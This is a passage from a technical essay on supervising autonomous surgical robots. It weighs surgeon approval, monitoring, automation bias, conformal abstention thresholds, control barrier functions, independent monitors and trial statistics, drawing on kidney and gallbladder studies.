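| Approval of each step | Consents before each step begins | Whether the last step is complete and the next one suits what is now in view | Usually minutes; less if the patient is bleeding |
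| Approval before irreversible acts | Consents before clips, cuts and heat | Which structure is between the jaws, and what lies behind it | Usually minutes; less if the patient is bleeding |
| Veto period | Objects within, say, ten seconds, or the robot goes ahead | The same, and that the countdown has started | The length of the countdown |
| Monitoring with a stop button | Watches and stops the robot if something looks wrong | What the robot is about to do, before it does it | Seconds, or less once scissors start to close |

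A surgeon who approved the whole plan of a gallbladder removal before the operation would have plenty of time but little to judge, because nobody would have exposed the duct yet.

Requiring approval only for irreversible acts avoids most interruptions, but someone has to decide in advance which acts count. Asking for approval of the cut but not of the first clip would be a mistake, because anyone who sees three clips on a tube is likely to assume that it has already been correctly identified.

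A veto period, in which the robot proceeds unless the surgeon objects, is a weaker safeguard than explicit approval because the surgeon may fail to object while talking to the anaesthetist, not because they agree. Inattention then lets the cut go ahead, whereas it would only delay the operation if the robot had to wait for approval.

Monitoring demands the most from the surgeon. The supervisor has to watch continuously and correctly predict what the robot will do next (*Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*, 2025).

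### Approval before every cut into a kidney

The most detailed test of repeated approval used the kidney tumour robot of Kilmer and colleagues, which, like SRT-H, comes from Krieger's laboratory. The robot operates on hydrogel phantom kidneys that the team cast from four patients' CT scans. The set-up imitates open surgery, with the kidney exposed and the surrounding organs out of the way.

Healthy tissue hides the underside of the tumour, and the robot can't rely on a scan made beforehand to locate it, because the scan no longer matches the kidney once cutting and pulling begin. The team therefore trained neural networks to infer the hidden anatomy from the visible surface, using about 10,000 simulated states for each patient of a partly cut kidney with the tumour partly lifted. Compared with CT scans at 16 stages of dissection, the predicted centre of the tumour was off by 2.1 mm on average.

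The operation repeats the same cycle for every cut:

1. A depth camera records the shape of the exposed surface.
2. The network infers where the tumour, the kidney and the 6 mm layer of healthy tissue around the tumour now are.
3. The software plans the next cut and displays it.
4. The supervisor approves the plan, or rejects it and sends the robot back to record the surface again.
5. One arm cuts with an electrically heated needle while the other holds the tumour with a vacuum gripper.

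The first cut goes around the tumour, and later cuts pass beneath it, 3 mm apart. A state machine, as in STAR, controls the order of the cuts. Kilmer and colleagues avoided a learned policy like SRT-H's, which relies on correcting its errors, because a cut into a tumour often can't be seen or corrected during the operation.

The system has four layers of protection:

- An assistant can switch off outside control of the arms or unplug the cutting instrument.
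- The supervisor can halt the software at any moment, which triggers a controlled stop of the arms within a hundredth of a second.
- The controller limits the needle to 2 mm per second while it cuts, compared with 60 mm per second in free space.
- The cutting arm does not move until the supervisor has approved the displayed plan.

Kilmer and colleagues call plan approval the principal safeguard against unintended cutting. The other safeguards are not enough, because even at the speed limit of 2 mm per second, a needle heading straight through a 6 mm margin reaches the tumour in three seconds. In that time the supervisor has to notice the error, decide that it matters and stop the robot. The closest point of the finished cuts was on average 2.2 mm from the tumour, or about one second away at that speed. Because the tumour is hidden, much of that time could pass before anything looks wrong.

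### Eight successes and twenty rejected plans

The robot made 77 cuts to remove eight tumours, two from copies of each patient's kidney. All eight had negative margins. The supervisor asked for a new plan 20 times. The gripper failed to hold the tumour three times, all on copies of one patient's kidney, and a person reattached it by hand.

For comparison, the team tested a version that recorded the surface only once, at the start, and then assumed the tumour moved rigidly with the gripper. A urologic surgeon also removed one tumour of each type by hand.

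| | Robot with updated imaging | Robot without updates | Surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative margins | 8 of 8 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Average duration | 12 min 2 s | 6 min 31 s | 3 min 46 s |
| Average kidney tissue removed | 11.6 cm³ | 7.4 cm³ | 5.2 cm³ |
| Average closest distance to the tumour | 2.2 mm | Not measurable | 0.6 mm |

The surgeon took less than a third as long as the robot and removed less than half as much kidney tissue. Part of the difference in tissue comes from the robot's 6 mm target margin, since the surgeon chose their own margin and cut within a millimetre of the tumour every time. The phantoms didn't bleed, which made the work easier for both.

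Without updated imaging, the robot cut into the tumour in three of four attempts, and the supervisor aborted the other when the needle got too close to the gripper, a danger anyone could see. These attempts are also a small test of monitoring, because the supervisor had the same means of stopping the robot. The supervisor didn't stop it before any of the three punctures. They may have let this version continue for the sake of the comparison, but they probably couldn't have seen the punctures coming anyway.

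The robot and its supervisor together achieved the perfect score with updated imaging. If the supervisor rejected one displayed plan each time they requested a new one, they saw 97 plans and rejected about one in five. Eight of the rejections came in a single operation, and two operations had none. Kilmer and colleagues explain that the software sometimes failed to separate the kidney cleanly from its background, and the supervisor occasionally stepped in when the inferred anatomy therefore differed substantially from what they could see.

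Nobody knows what would have happened if the robot had carried out the 20 rejected plans. If all of them had avoided the tumour, the robot's planning alone would also have produced eight negative margins. If each of the six operations with rejections had included at least one harmful plan, only two of the eight would have succeeded. Running the rejected plans on spare phantoms, or calculating afterwards how close each rejected path came to the tumour, would have narrowed this range considerably.

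### Approval as a filter

A simple model treats the surgeon as a filter that catches some of the robot's bad plans:

remaining error = p × (1 − d)

If the robot has a 1% chance of proposing a harmful plan, a surgeon who catches 90% of such plans reduces the error rate to 0.1%, and one who catches half reduces it to 0.5%. Surgeons now cause a major bile duct injury in roughly 0.2% of gallbladder removals. To match that rate, the surgeon approving the robot's plans would have to catch 80% of the harmful ones.

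The more cuts an operation needs, the more likely it is that at least one will be harmful. The kidney robot made about ten per tumour. If each plan had an independent 1% chance of being harmful, 9.6% of operations without approval would include at least one harmful cut. With approval, 4.9% would if the surgeon caught half of the harmful plans, and 1.0% would if the surgeon caught 90%. Catching half would make such a robot perform about as well as surgeons do now, judging by the 5.5% of partial kidney removals that leave tumour at the cut surface.

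A single value of d hides the fact that some errors are much easier to see than others. Suppose that the robot's 1% consists of 0.8% visible errors, such as a plan that runs off the edge of the kidney, and 0.2% hidden ones, such as a tumour that lies deeper than the network inferred. If the surgeon catches 95% of the visible errors and 10% of the hidden ones, the remaining error is

0.8% × 0.05 + 0.2% × 0.90 = 0.22%

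and d is 78% overall. If engineers then eliminate every visible error, p falls from 1% to 0.2%, but the remaining error falls only from 0.22% to 0.18%, because the surgeon was already catching most of what the engineers fixed. The surgeon's d is now 10%. A high d measured on an early robot therefore says little about how much approval will add to a better one.

In gallbladder removal, mistaking the main bile duct for the cystic duct often goes unnoticed, because the same illusion can mislead both the robot and the surgeon.

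### How often people catch a machine's mistakes

No study seems to have measured d for surgeons who approve a robot's cuts. The closest evidence comes mostly from radiology, where doctors accept or reject the findings of image-reading software. Much of this evidence shows automation bias.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, calls an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest estimate. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

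*AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, from July 2026, used real software, which was wrong in 12% of cases. Readers followed it in 70% of its misses and 76% of its false alarms, so d was roughly 30% for misses and 24% for false alarms. The software still improved their overall performance a great deal, so a doctor can do better with a machine's help and still be poor at catching its mistakes.

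Experience seems to help people resist software's mistakes, though not reliably. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists read 20 brain scans twice, once with detection software and once without, at least four weeks apart. The software raised a false alarm on half the scans. The three least experienced readers rated the falsely marked spots as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings without the software, but in only 7 with it. The three most experienced gave that rating 19 times both with and without it. Two radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up the software's findings for legal reasons even when they doubted them.

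Some doctors are willing to contradict a machine. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (January 2026), a second reader had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision when a wrong first opinion came from AI rather than from a colleague. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (2025) found 86 instances in which at least five radiologists contradicted the software, and the radiologists were right in 76. This record is a good reason to take their objections seriously, but it doesn't measure how many of the software's mistakes they accepted.

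The most direct evidence about surgeons concerns written advice. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* (2026) describes a test by Leon and colleagues in which surgeons rated five language models' answers to 15 complex heart surgery cases. The surgeons then saw expert answers and could revise their ratings. They changed 7.6% of the ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.6% the other way, so their first judgments were more often too generous than too harsh.

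These results suggest that a d of 90% would be optimistic, but they don't give a figure for surgery. A surgeon who has watched the dissection knows more about the patient than a radiologist who opens an unfamiliar scan, and has a stronger reason to be careful. But the machine's mistakes were common in these experiments. If p were 1%, a surgeon who approved the identification of the duct in 200 operations a year would see only two wrong identifications, and people tend to miss things they rarely see.

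Surgeons might also come to approve steps out of habit. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* (August 2026) warns that repeatedly accepting a machine's recommendations can turn active reasoning into passive confirmation. A SAGES white paper, *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (2026), raises a similar concern. The concern is plausible, but neither passage offers measurements, and fatigue from approving one surgical plan after another is largely unstudied.

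Hospitals could measure d directly by occasionally displaying a deliberately wrong plan while the instruments are locked. Airports test their baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. It would probably also help if the surgeon marked the cystic duct before seeing the robot's choice, so that the choice couldn't influence the mark. The robot could then proceed only if the two matched.

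### Knowing when to take over

When a surgeon only monitors, d also depends on how quickly they step in. The closest experiment, *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), tested supervision of a moving robot, not surgery. Twenty-seven people supervised a simulated robot as it moved through mapped areas, and intervened when they thought it had failed. Novices relied on obvious signs, such as a robot stuck near a wall. People who knew the robot's behaviour gave it more time to solve the problem itself.

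That patience makes sense with a robot that usually recovers, as SRT-H does. An experienced supervisor would soon learn that a strange approach is normally harmless and that waiting is nearly always the right choice. In the rare case when it isn't, the robot could cut the wrong tube before the supervisor intervened.

The surgeon may also have to do more than stop the robot. If an artery is bleeding, they have to work out what the robot was doing, take the controls and continue with the instruments in positions they didn't choose. It isn't known how long this takes in surgery, but it must take longer than pressing a button to stop the robot.

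### Does relying on a machine erode the skill to check it?

The best-known evidence that it does comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarizes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting polyps. The study covered only examinations done without the software. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

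The study was observational, and the patients seen before and after the software arrived differed somewhat. The doctors may also simply have been busier afterwards. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), noted that the total number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with the software. The experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before and 27.2% afterwards. The inexperienced doctors improved while they had the software, but their statistically adjusted results afterwards were about the same as before.

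The Norwegian study has a better design, because its comparison was planned in advance and it followed the same doctors through all three phases. But its results don't rule out a real decline. For the experienced doctors, the margin of uncertainty includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland.

Surgeons who approve a robot's plans could lose more skill than these doctors, who still performed colonoscopies themselves. A surgeon who approves the robot's dissections but no longer dissects gets less practice at recognising a cystic duct and at taking over when something goes wrong. Surgeons who trained alongside such robots might never fully acquire either skill. If so, d would decline over the years even if the robot stayed the same.

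### The case against asking every time

Approval takes time and breaks the surgeon's concentration. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (Colan, Davila and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 studies of robots that assist a surgeon without continuous instructions. Several reported a lower workload, shorter tasks or fewer interruptions. In one, a camera that adjusted itself to the phase of the task shortened the work by about 25%. None of the studies involved patients, and about 70% concerned guiding a camera. They make a good case for letting a robot take reversible actions without approval but provide little support for letting it cut without approval.

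Delay itself can also do harm, for example while a kidney's artery is clamped. But approval was probably not the main reason the robot took 12 minutes in the phantom experiments. Kilmer and colleagues blame the arm's repeated movements between its imaging and cutting positions.

A more serious objection is that the robot may detect more than the surgeon. A surgeon cutting deep in a kidney relies on memory of a scan, while the robot has an updated estimate of where the tumour lies. *Artificial intelligence–based anatomical recognition improves surgeon decision-making during robotic gastrectomy* (May 2026) found that surgeons chose fewer unsafe incision lines for a stomach cancer operation when software showed them the anatomy. If the software recognises anatomy better than the surgeon, the surgeon will sometimes reject a good plan in favour of a worse one.

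Suppose a robot proposes a harmful cut 0.1% of the time. The surgeon catches 20% of these but rejects 5% of the good plans. After every rejection, the surgeon makes the cut by hand, with a 0.5% chance of harm. Approval then prevents harm in about 0.020% of cuts and causes it in about 0.025%, so patients would be slightly safer without it. The result depends heavily on what happens after a rejection. If the robot only records the surface again and makes a new plan, as in the kidney experiments, a mistaken rejection mainly causes a delay.

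The case for approval is stronger in gallbladder removal, at least for an early robot. The robot would pause for approval twice, before the first clip on the duct and before the first clip on the artery, adding perhaps a minute in all. If it misidentified the duct in 1% of operations and surgeons caught only 30% of those errors, approval would prevent three injuries per thousand operations, which is more than surgeons now cause.

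## Checks a robot can make before and during a cut

A robot can test for itself some of what a surgeon judges before approving a cut. Each step then has conditions for starting, limits that apply while the robot moves, and a test for whether the step is complete. If a condition fails, the robot stops or calls a person.

The following conditions for closing and dividing the cystic duct are an illustration, because no published robot applies all of them.

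| When | What must hold | What the robot does otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first clip | All three criteria of the critical view of safety; a duct narrow enough for a clip to span; a second source, such as fluorescence, that agrees on which duct this is | Dissects further or calls the surgeon |
| Before the cut | Two clips across the full width of the duct on the side that stays, and one on the gallbladder's side; nothing but the duct between the blades; a loaded clip applier within reach | Keeps the blades open |
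| During movement | Blades outside a protected region around the main bile duct and the liver's artery; force and speed below set limits; both ducts in view | Slows down, stops or backs away |
| After the cut | Two separate ends; clips still in place; no bile or blood over the next half minute | Calls the surgeon and leaves the artery alone |

The list includes the duct's width because a duct too wide for the clip may be the main bile duct. The completion test happens after the robot has cut a duct, so it can't prevent that cut, but it can still prevent the second, higher cut that makes the typical injury worse.

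### The critical view of safety

The most important starting condition is the critical view, which predates all of these robots. According to *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room* (2026), Strasberg and colleagues described it in 1995, drawing on their experience of open surgery and on direct observation of the then-new keyhole method. Each of its three criteria guards against a different mistake. Clearing the triangle reveals any structure hidden there. Detaching the lower third of the gallbladder exposes anything that runs past it into the liver. Only two structures should enter the gallbladder, because a third might be an extra artery or a sign that the surgeon has misread the anatomy.

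Surgeons often clip without meeting all three criteria. The largest collection of evidence comes from a competition SAGES organised for recognition software. *The SAGES Critical View of Safety Challenge* (Alapatt, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes its 1,000 videos from 54 institutions in 24 countries. Each shows the 90 seconds before the first clip on the duct or artery. Three surgeons from a trained pool of 20 judged each video. By majority vote, all three criteria were met in 267 videos. The triangle was clear in 600, only two structures entered the gallbladder in 413, and the lower third was free in 395.

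So in nearly three quarters of these operations, the surgeon placed a clip when a panel would have judged the view incomplete. The dataset doesn't record injuries, but if they occurred at the usual rate of about two per thousand, almost all of these patients were uninjured. An incomplete view is therefore a poor predictor of injury in any one patient, and a robot that required the full view would not make many of the cuts that surgeons make safely. That may be acceptable, because the robot could often get the full view by dissecting further. Alapatt and colleagues cite studies in which surgeons achieved it in 90–95% of operations. In a badly inflamed gallbladder, however, further dissection may itself be dangerous, and the robot would have to hand over to a surgeon.

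Alapatt and colleagues also write that the critical view prevents over 97% of major bile duct injuries, citing Way and colleagues. But the 97% in that study is the share of injuries that came from a visual illusion, not the share the critical view would have prevented.

### How well software recognises the view

Two systems from the early 2020s established the main approaches. DeepCVS outlined the anatomy in an image and then judged the three criteria. GoNoGoNet coloured the image to show safe and dangerous areas for dissection.

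Thirteen teams entered the SAGES competition. Their programs scored every image on each criterion, and the organisers measured average precision, which is high when images that meet a criterion score above those that don't. The best program averaged 69.1 out of 100, compared with 59.1 for an existing system that the organisers retrained. The best results on the individual criteria were 85 for the cleared triangle, 66 for the detached lower third, and 59 for the two structures. The two-structures criterion is arguably the closest to the mistake that injures patients.

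Plain accuracy makes the programs look better than they are. The top five were right about the two structures in 89–90% of images, but a program that always answered "no" would be right in about 88%, because only about 12% of the images in the dataset meet that criterion. Alapatt and colleagues conclude that the best systems are approaching expert level, partly because they beat an "expert lower bound". Beating this bound is weak evidence, because it represents an imaginary surgeon who takes the minority side whenever the three raters disagree.

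For 313 of the 1,000 videos in *When accuracy hides risk* (Xiang, Yu and Xu, 2026), the three surgeons disagreed about whether all the criteria were met. Software trained on their judgments has no firmer standard to learn from.

Performance also falls under less favourable conditions. The organisers rescored every program on ten subsets of the test videos, which differed in camera, country, imaging method and so on. They dropped the worst subset and took the lowest remaining score. The best program got 59.1 on this measure, ten points below the best overall result. Hospitals can also differ in how often their images meet the two-structures criterion. In *Optimizing Latent Graph Representations of Surgical Scenes for Zero-Shot Domain Transfer* (2024), 16–24% of images from Endoscapes, a French dataset, met it, compared with 2–3% of images from a hospital in Sichuan. Even if the software worked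 equally well in both places, a positive answer would be wrong far more often in Sichuan, because so few images there meet the criterion.

Programs that mark safe and dangerous zones have similar trouble. *Systematic review on the use of artificial intelligence to identify anatomical structures* includes a 2024 model that marked 82% of the area surgeons considered safe to dissect, but more than half of what it marked as safe lay outside that area (a precision of 48%). *CasCVS-Net* (2026) notes that software still has trouble locating the triangle and the plate of tissue between gallbladder and liver, both of which it needs to judge the view. Sonoda, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety*, describe a more modest program, trained on 73 videos, that highlights the gallbladder's surface and an "alert zone"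 around the tissue containing the main duct but does not mark anything as safe to cut.

A place labelled "safe" may only be one where a surgeon was about to act. Song, Long and colleagues (2026), in *SurgAM*, trained a model to show a robot where it could clip, pull or suction. They took the correct answer to be the place where a surgeon's instrument was about to touch the tissue, so a surgeon about to clip the main bile duct by mistake would also supply a "safe" example. They had 231 such sequences for clipping. Across the three actions, the centre of the predicted region was off by an average of about 10% of the image's diagonal. If the image covered 8 cm from corner to corner, that would be about 8 mm, which could be enough to reach the main duct. Some predictions counted as errors may have been equally good places to act, since each image had only one accepted answer.

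Hospitals have barely tested any of these checks as a safeguard. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* examined 39 reports of systems that identify anatomy during gallbladder removal. Twenty-four described tests done only offline or on data from the same source, eight described tests on later or outside cases, and six described feasibility tests in the operating room. One followed a system after its introduction. None of the 39 reports showed fewer bile duct injuries.

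### Recognising a phase does not make the next one safe

Software is better at recognising the phase of an operation, such as dissection or clipping. Researchers have worked on this for years with public video collections such as HeiChole. *Comparative Validation of Machine Learning Algorithms for Surgical Workflow and Skill Analysis* (2021) introduced HeiChole, which contains videos of 33 gallbladder removals from three German centres. Ideally, a robot could use the same software to decide when to start the next step.

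A phase label describes what the surgeon is doing, whether or not it is wise. All 1,000 videos in the SAGES collection end with the surgeon placing a clip, and in 733 of them the surgeon did so without the full critical view. A perfect phase recogniser would still report in every video that dissection was over and clipping had begun. A robot that learned from these labels when to start clipping would learn to start when surgeons do, with or without that view. SRT-H has much the same limitation, since it changes task when its images resemble the next task in the recordings.

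*Jumpstarting Surgical Computer Vision* (Alapatt et al., 2023) points out that phase recognition depends on following events over a long period, while judging the critical view depends on fine detail. A robot needs phase recognition to know which checks apply, but it must make those checks separately.

### Setting a threshold for abstention

Since the software is often wrong, a robot should act on the software's answer only when its score is high enough, and otherwise call a person. Conformal prediction can set that threshold with a guarantee about errors, without assuming that the scores are true probabilities. This is useful because the most accurate program in the SAGES competition ranked ninth of 13 at matching its probabilities to the surgeons' confidence.

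Xiang and colleagues apply the method to the critical view. For each second of video, their program estimates the probability of each criterion and multiplies the three. It takes the lowest result over three seconds, to ignore brief spikes, and the highest value this reaches is the video's score. The threshold then follows from held-out cases, meaning operations that played no part in training:

1. Collect n operations in which experts judged the view incomplete.
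2. Sort their scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate, ε.
4. Use the score in position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, as the threshold, and confirm the view only when a new score is higher.

Suppose there are 19 such operations and ε is 10%. The position is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th score is 0.71 and the 19th is 0.83, the threshold is 0.71. Now suppose the view is also incomplete in a twentieth patient. If this patient comes from the same population as the other 19, their score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. It exceeds 0.71 only if it takes one of the top two places, which has a probability of 2 in 20, or 10%.

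A stricter limit requires more operations. With 19 operations and an ε of 1%, the threshold would be at position 20 in a list of 19, so the robot would have to abstain every time. Setting a threshold requires at least 99 operations for an ε of 1% and 999 for 0.1%.

The guarantee limits the share of incomplete views that the software confirms, not the share of its confirmations that are wrong. Xiang and colleagues set ε at 10%, and on the 300 test videos of the SAGES collection the software wrongly confirmed 25 of 238 incomplete views, almost exactly the intended rate. But it confirmed only 29 of the 62 complete views, so 25 of its 54 confirmations (46%) were wrong.

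### When the guarantee fails

The argument depends on the new patient being like the earlier ones. Xiang and colleagues found that the errors were concentrated in "disputed" videos, in which one of the three surgeons would have passed the view. The software wrongly confirmed 8 of 39 disputed videos (21%) and 17 of the other 199 (9%). At a hospital where half of the incomplete views were of the disputed kind, the same threshold would give an error rate of about

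0.5 × 21% + 0.5 × 9% = 15%

and nothing in the software would signal that the promised 10% no longer held. Different cameras or more inflamed gallbladders could raise the rate further. Even the two parts of the SAGES collection weren't alike, with 29% complete views among the training videos and 21% among the test videos.

Xiang and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions about how the panel is drawn, better software concentrates its errors further on borderline views. If the overall error rate stays at 10%, a program that recognises what surgeons recognise will make fewer errors on obviously incomplete views and more on borderline ones. Their data fit this only loosely. Among 11 programs, the more accurate ones tended to confirm more disputed videos, but the uncertainty range just includes the possibility of no relationship, and on the test videos the less accurate of two programs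 did worse. How serious these errors are is also debatable, since a third of the panel agreed with the software. But if only one surgeon in three would accept a view, a robot has good reason to ask a surgeon before cutting.

Counting images as if they were separate operations also invalidates the guarantee. Suppose there are 20 operations with 90 images each, and in one operation an illusion makes every image score highly. Then 90 of the 1,800 images, or 5%, are misleading. Because all 90 come from one patient, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%. Treating the images as independent would wrongly narrow that range to about 4% to 6%.

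Repeated checks within an operation cause errors too. If each image had a separate 1% chance of a false confirmation, a robot that looked once a second for 90 seconds and acted on the first confirmation would be wrong with a probability of

1 − 0.99⁹⁰ = 60%

Xiang and colleagues avoid this by using the highest score in the whole video, so the guarantee covers every look within the 90 seconds, but it wouldn't cover a robot that kept looking for ten minutes.

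They also propose a stricter rule with a single threshold that keeps the risk low enough in each of several groups, including disputed videos and individual countries and camera makers. Each group needs at least 22 calibration cases for 90% confidence that its risk is within a 10% limit, and at least 230 for a 1% limit. On the test videos, this rule wrongly confirmed 2 of the 39 disputed views, but it confirmed only 10% of complete views in time, compared with 35% under the ordinary threshold. It gave five confirmations per 100 operations, about two of them wrong, so a robot that relied on it would call a surgeon in the other 95 and proceed with an incomplete view in about two.

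Xiang and colleagues' recognition software was weaker than the best in the competition, so better figures are probably already possible. They intend the result only as advice and say that a confirmation doesn't authorise clipping.

### Limits while the instrument moves

A robot that passes its starting checks can still do harm on the way to the duct. Several kinds of limits can reduce this risk without relying on the policy that controls its movement.

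A forbidden region is a space that the controller keeps the instrument out of, whatever the policy commands. Knee robots already use such regions to keep the saw away from soft tissue. A force limit can stop forceps from tearing what they hold, if the robot can measure the force on the tissue and not just in its own motors. A speed limit gives people and software more time to react. The kidney robot's needle, for example, moves at no more than 2 mm per second while cutting.

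A fixed speed limit is crude, because a blade can safely move faster when it is far from anything important. A control barrier function ties the permitted speed to the remaining distance. Engineers define a quantity h that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of the forbidden region. The controller then allows only movements that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. In words, the safety margin may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what is left of it.

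Consider a blade moving straight toward a vessel that it must not approach closer than 2 mm. If d is the distance to the vessel in millimetres, then h = d − 2. If the blade approaches at speed v, h falls at the same speed, and the condition becomes

v ≤ α(d − 2)

With α set at 0.5 per second, the limits are:

| Distance to the vessel | h | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 8 mm | 4 mm/s |
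| 6 mm | 4 mm | 2 mm/s |
| 4 mm | 2 mm | 1 mm/s |
| 2 mm | 0 mm | 0 mm/s |

Even if the blade always moves as fast as the rule permits, h shrinks as 8e^(−0.5t), so it drops to about 1 mm after four seconds and never reaches zero. If a learned policy outputs a speed of 5 mm per second at a distance of 4 mm, the controller reduces it to the nearest permitted speed, 1 mm per second. The policy can be as opaque as SRT-H's, because the guarantee comes from the filter applied to its output.

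Living tissue moves, so the controller also has to subtract the speed at which the vessel approaches the blade. If breathing pushes the vessel forward at 3 mm per second when the blade is 4 mm away, the permitted speed is 1 − 3 = −2 mm per second, so the blade must retreat at 2 mm per second. Real arms also need time to brake, which requires a more complex condition.

### A guarantee about an estimated position

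The robot has only a camera-based estimate of d, so the mathematical guarantee applies only to the vessel's estimated position. Suppose the software places the vessel 3 mm farther away than it is. The controller slows the blade correctly and stops it at an estimated distance of 2 mm. The estimated distances satisfy the condition throughout, but the blade stops 1 mm inside the real vessel.

If engineers know that the error never exceeds 3 mm, they can add this to the margin and use h = d − 5, where d is now the estimated distance. The blade then stops between 2 and 8 mm from the real vessel. But near the gallbladder's neck, a margin that large may leave no room to work. The error also usually has no hard maximum. In tests on phantoms, Kilmer and colleagues located the centre of a hidden tumour with an average error of 2.1 mm, so some errors were larger. A conformal threshold could give a distance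 that the error exceeds in only 5% of similar cases, but the controller's guarantee would then hold only about 95% of the time, and only for similar cases.

Mislabelling a duct is worse than misjudging its position. The robot has to touch the cystic duct to cut it, so the controller must leave that duct out of the forbidden region. If the software labels the main bile duct as the cystic duct, the controller removes protection from the structure that most needs it. The controller may still limit the blade's speed, but that doesn't stop it from cutting the wrong duct. Control barrier functions can prevent a slip into a neighbouring vessel, but Way and colleagues attributed only 3% of the bile duct injuries they studied to poor technique.

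### Independent monitors and shared failures

An independent monitor is a separate program that watches the robot and can stop it but can't direct it. Because it has less to do, it can be simpler and easier to test than the policy that controls the robot. Before the robot cuts the cystic duct, the monitor might count the clips, measure the duct and check what lies between the blades, keeping the scissors locked until all three results are acceptable.

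How much a monitor helps depends on whether it fails in the same operations as the robot. If each misidentifies the duct in 1% of operations and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01%

of operations, or one in 10,000. Now suppose that in 0.5% of operations inflammation and traction make the main duct look just like the cystic duct, so that any program using the camera image gets it wrong. In the remaining operations, each program errs independently 0.5% of the time. Each still has an error rate of about 1%, but both are wrong together in

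0.5% + 99.5% × 0.5% × 0.5% ≈ 0.5%

of operations, which is 50 times as often and more than twice the rate at which surgeons now cause major injuries. A third or fourth program using the same image would hardly change this.

These percentages are invented, but there is some evidence that different programs have trouble with the same cases. Xiang and colleagues compared seven recognition programs on the Endoscapes videos, using a measure on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The programs scored between 0.55 and 0.77 at telling complete views from clearly incomplete ones, but only between 0.49 and 0.61 at telling complete views from disputed ones. Using a different network did little to help with the disputed cases, though this result is suggestive at best because there were only 20 such cases and 18 of them came from a single lenient rater.

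### Fluorescence and ultrasound as a second source

A better monitor would use information that doesn't depend on how the tissue looks in ordinary light, such as fluorescence images. Before the operation, staff inject the dye indocyanine green into a vein. The liver passes the dye into the bile, and the bile ducts glow when the camera switches to near-infrared light. This can reveal a main duct hidden by fat.

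Fluorescence imaging is only partly independent of the ordinary camera view, because both normally come through the same endoscope and blood or smoke on the lens affects both. The light penetrates only a few millimetres of tissue, so a thick, inflamed layer can block it in the patients who need it most. The cystic duct and common bile duct both contain bile and glow alike, so software must tell them apart by their shape and connections. Training data are scarce. Fewer than one in ten of the SAGES videos used the dye, and the one study in the 2025 systematic review that combined AI landmarks with fluorescence apparently covered a single operation.

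Ultrasound is more independent, since it forms an image from echoes and can show ducts and blood vessels below the surface. But a probe has to touch the tissue, so the robot must change instruments and press on the anatomy it is trying to measure. An X-ray with dye in the ducts shows how they connect, and is perhaps the most direct way to tell which duct is which. But it exposes the patient to radiation, and someone has to put a tube into the duct, which already does some damage if it is the wrong one. The X-ray also has to be read correctly, and surgeons mostly misread it in the injuries that Way and colleagues studied.

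If a second source caught 80% of the illusions in the invented example, the rate at which the robot cut the wrong duct would fall from 0.5% to about 0.1%, which is below today's rate of major injury. That reduction depends on how the robot combines its sources. Wang and colleagues suggest keeping a single map of the anatomy and weighting each source by its uncertainty. For example, the robot would rely more on earlier scans when smoke covers the view, and more on ultrasound when a hidden vessel seems likely. They offer no experiments, but this is a sensible way to steer an instrument.

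A weighted average is less suitable for deciding whether to cut. Suppose the camera software gives a 99% probability that the tube is the cystic duct, and the fluorescence software gives 40%. If the camera has nine times the weight, the average is 93%, and a robot with a threshold of 90% would go ahead. A rule that required each source to pass the threshold would stop it. Before the first clip, stopping usually delays the operation by only a few minutes. A surgeon called to decide should see the two results side by side, since the disagreement between them is the best clue that something is wrong.

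## How many trials would show that unapproved cuts are safe

Checks can lower the chance of a wrong cut, but trials are needed to measure how low it has become. SRT-H has the best record so far, having completed its step on all eight pig gallbladders it was tested on. However, a robot that fails in nearly a third of operations could also succeed eight times in a row by chance.

### Eight operations without a failure

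Suppose a robot fails in a fraction p of operations, each independent of the others. The chance of n operations in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A robot that fails 10% of the time would complete eight operations without a failure 43% of the time, so eight successes are weak evidence against a failure rate of 10%. A robot that fails half the time would do so only 0.4% of the time, so eight successes make that rate very unlikely.

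Statisticians often draw the line at 5%. They reject every failure rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains is the one-sided 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)⁸ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 31%

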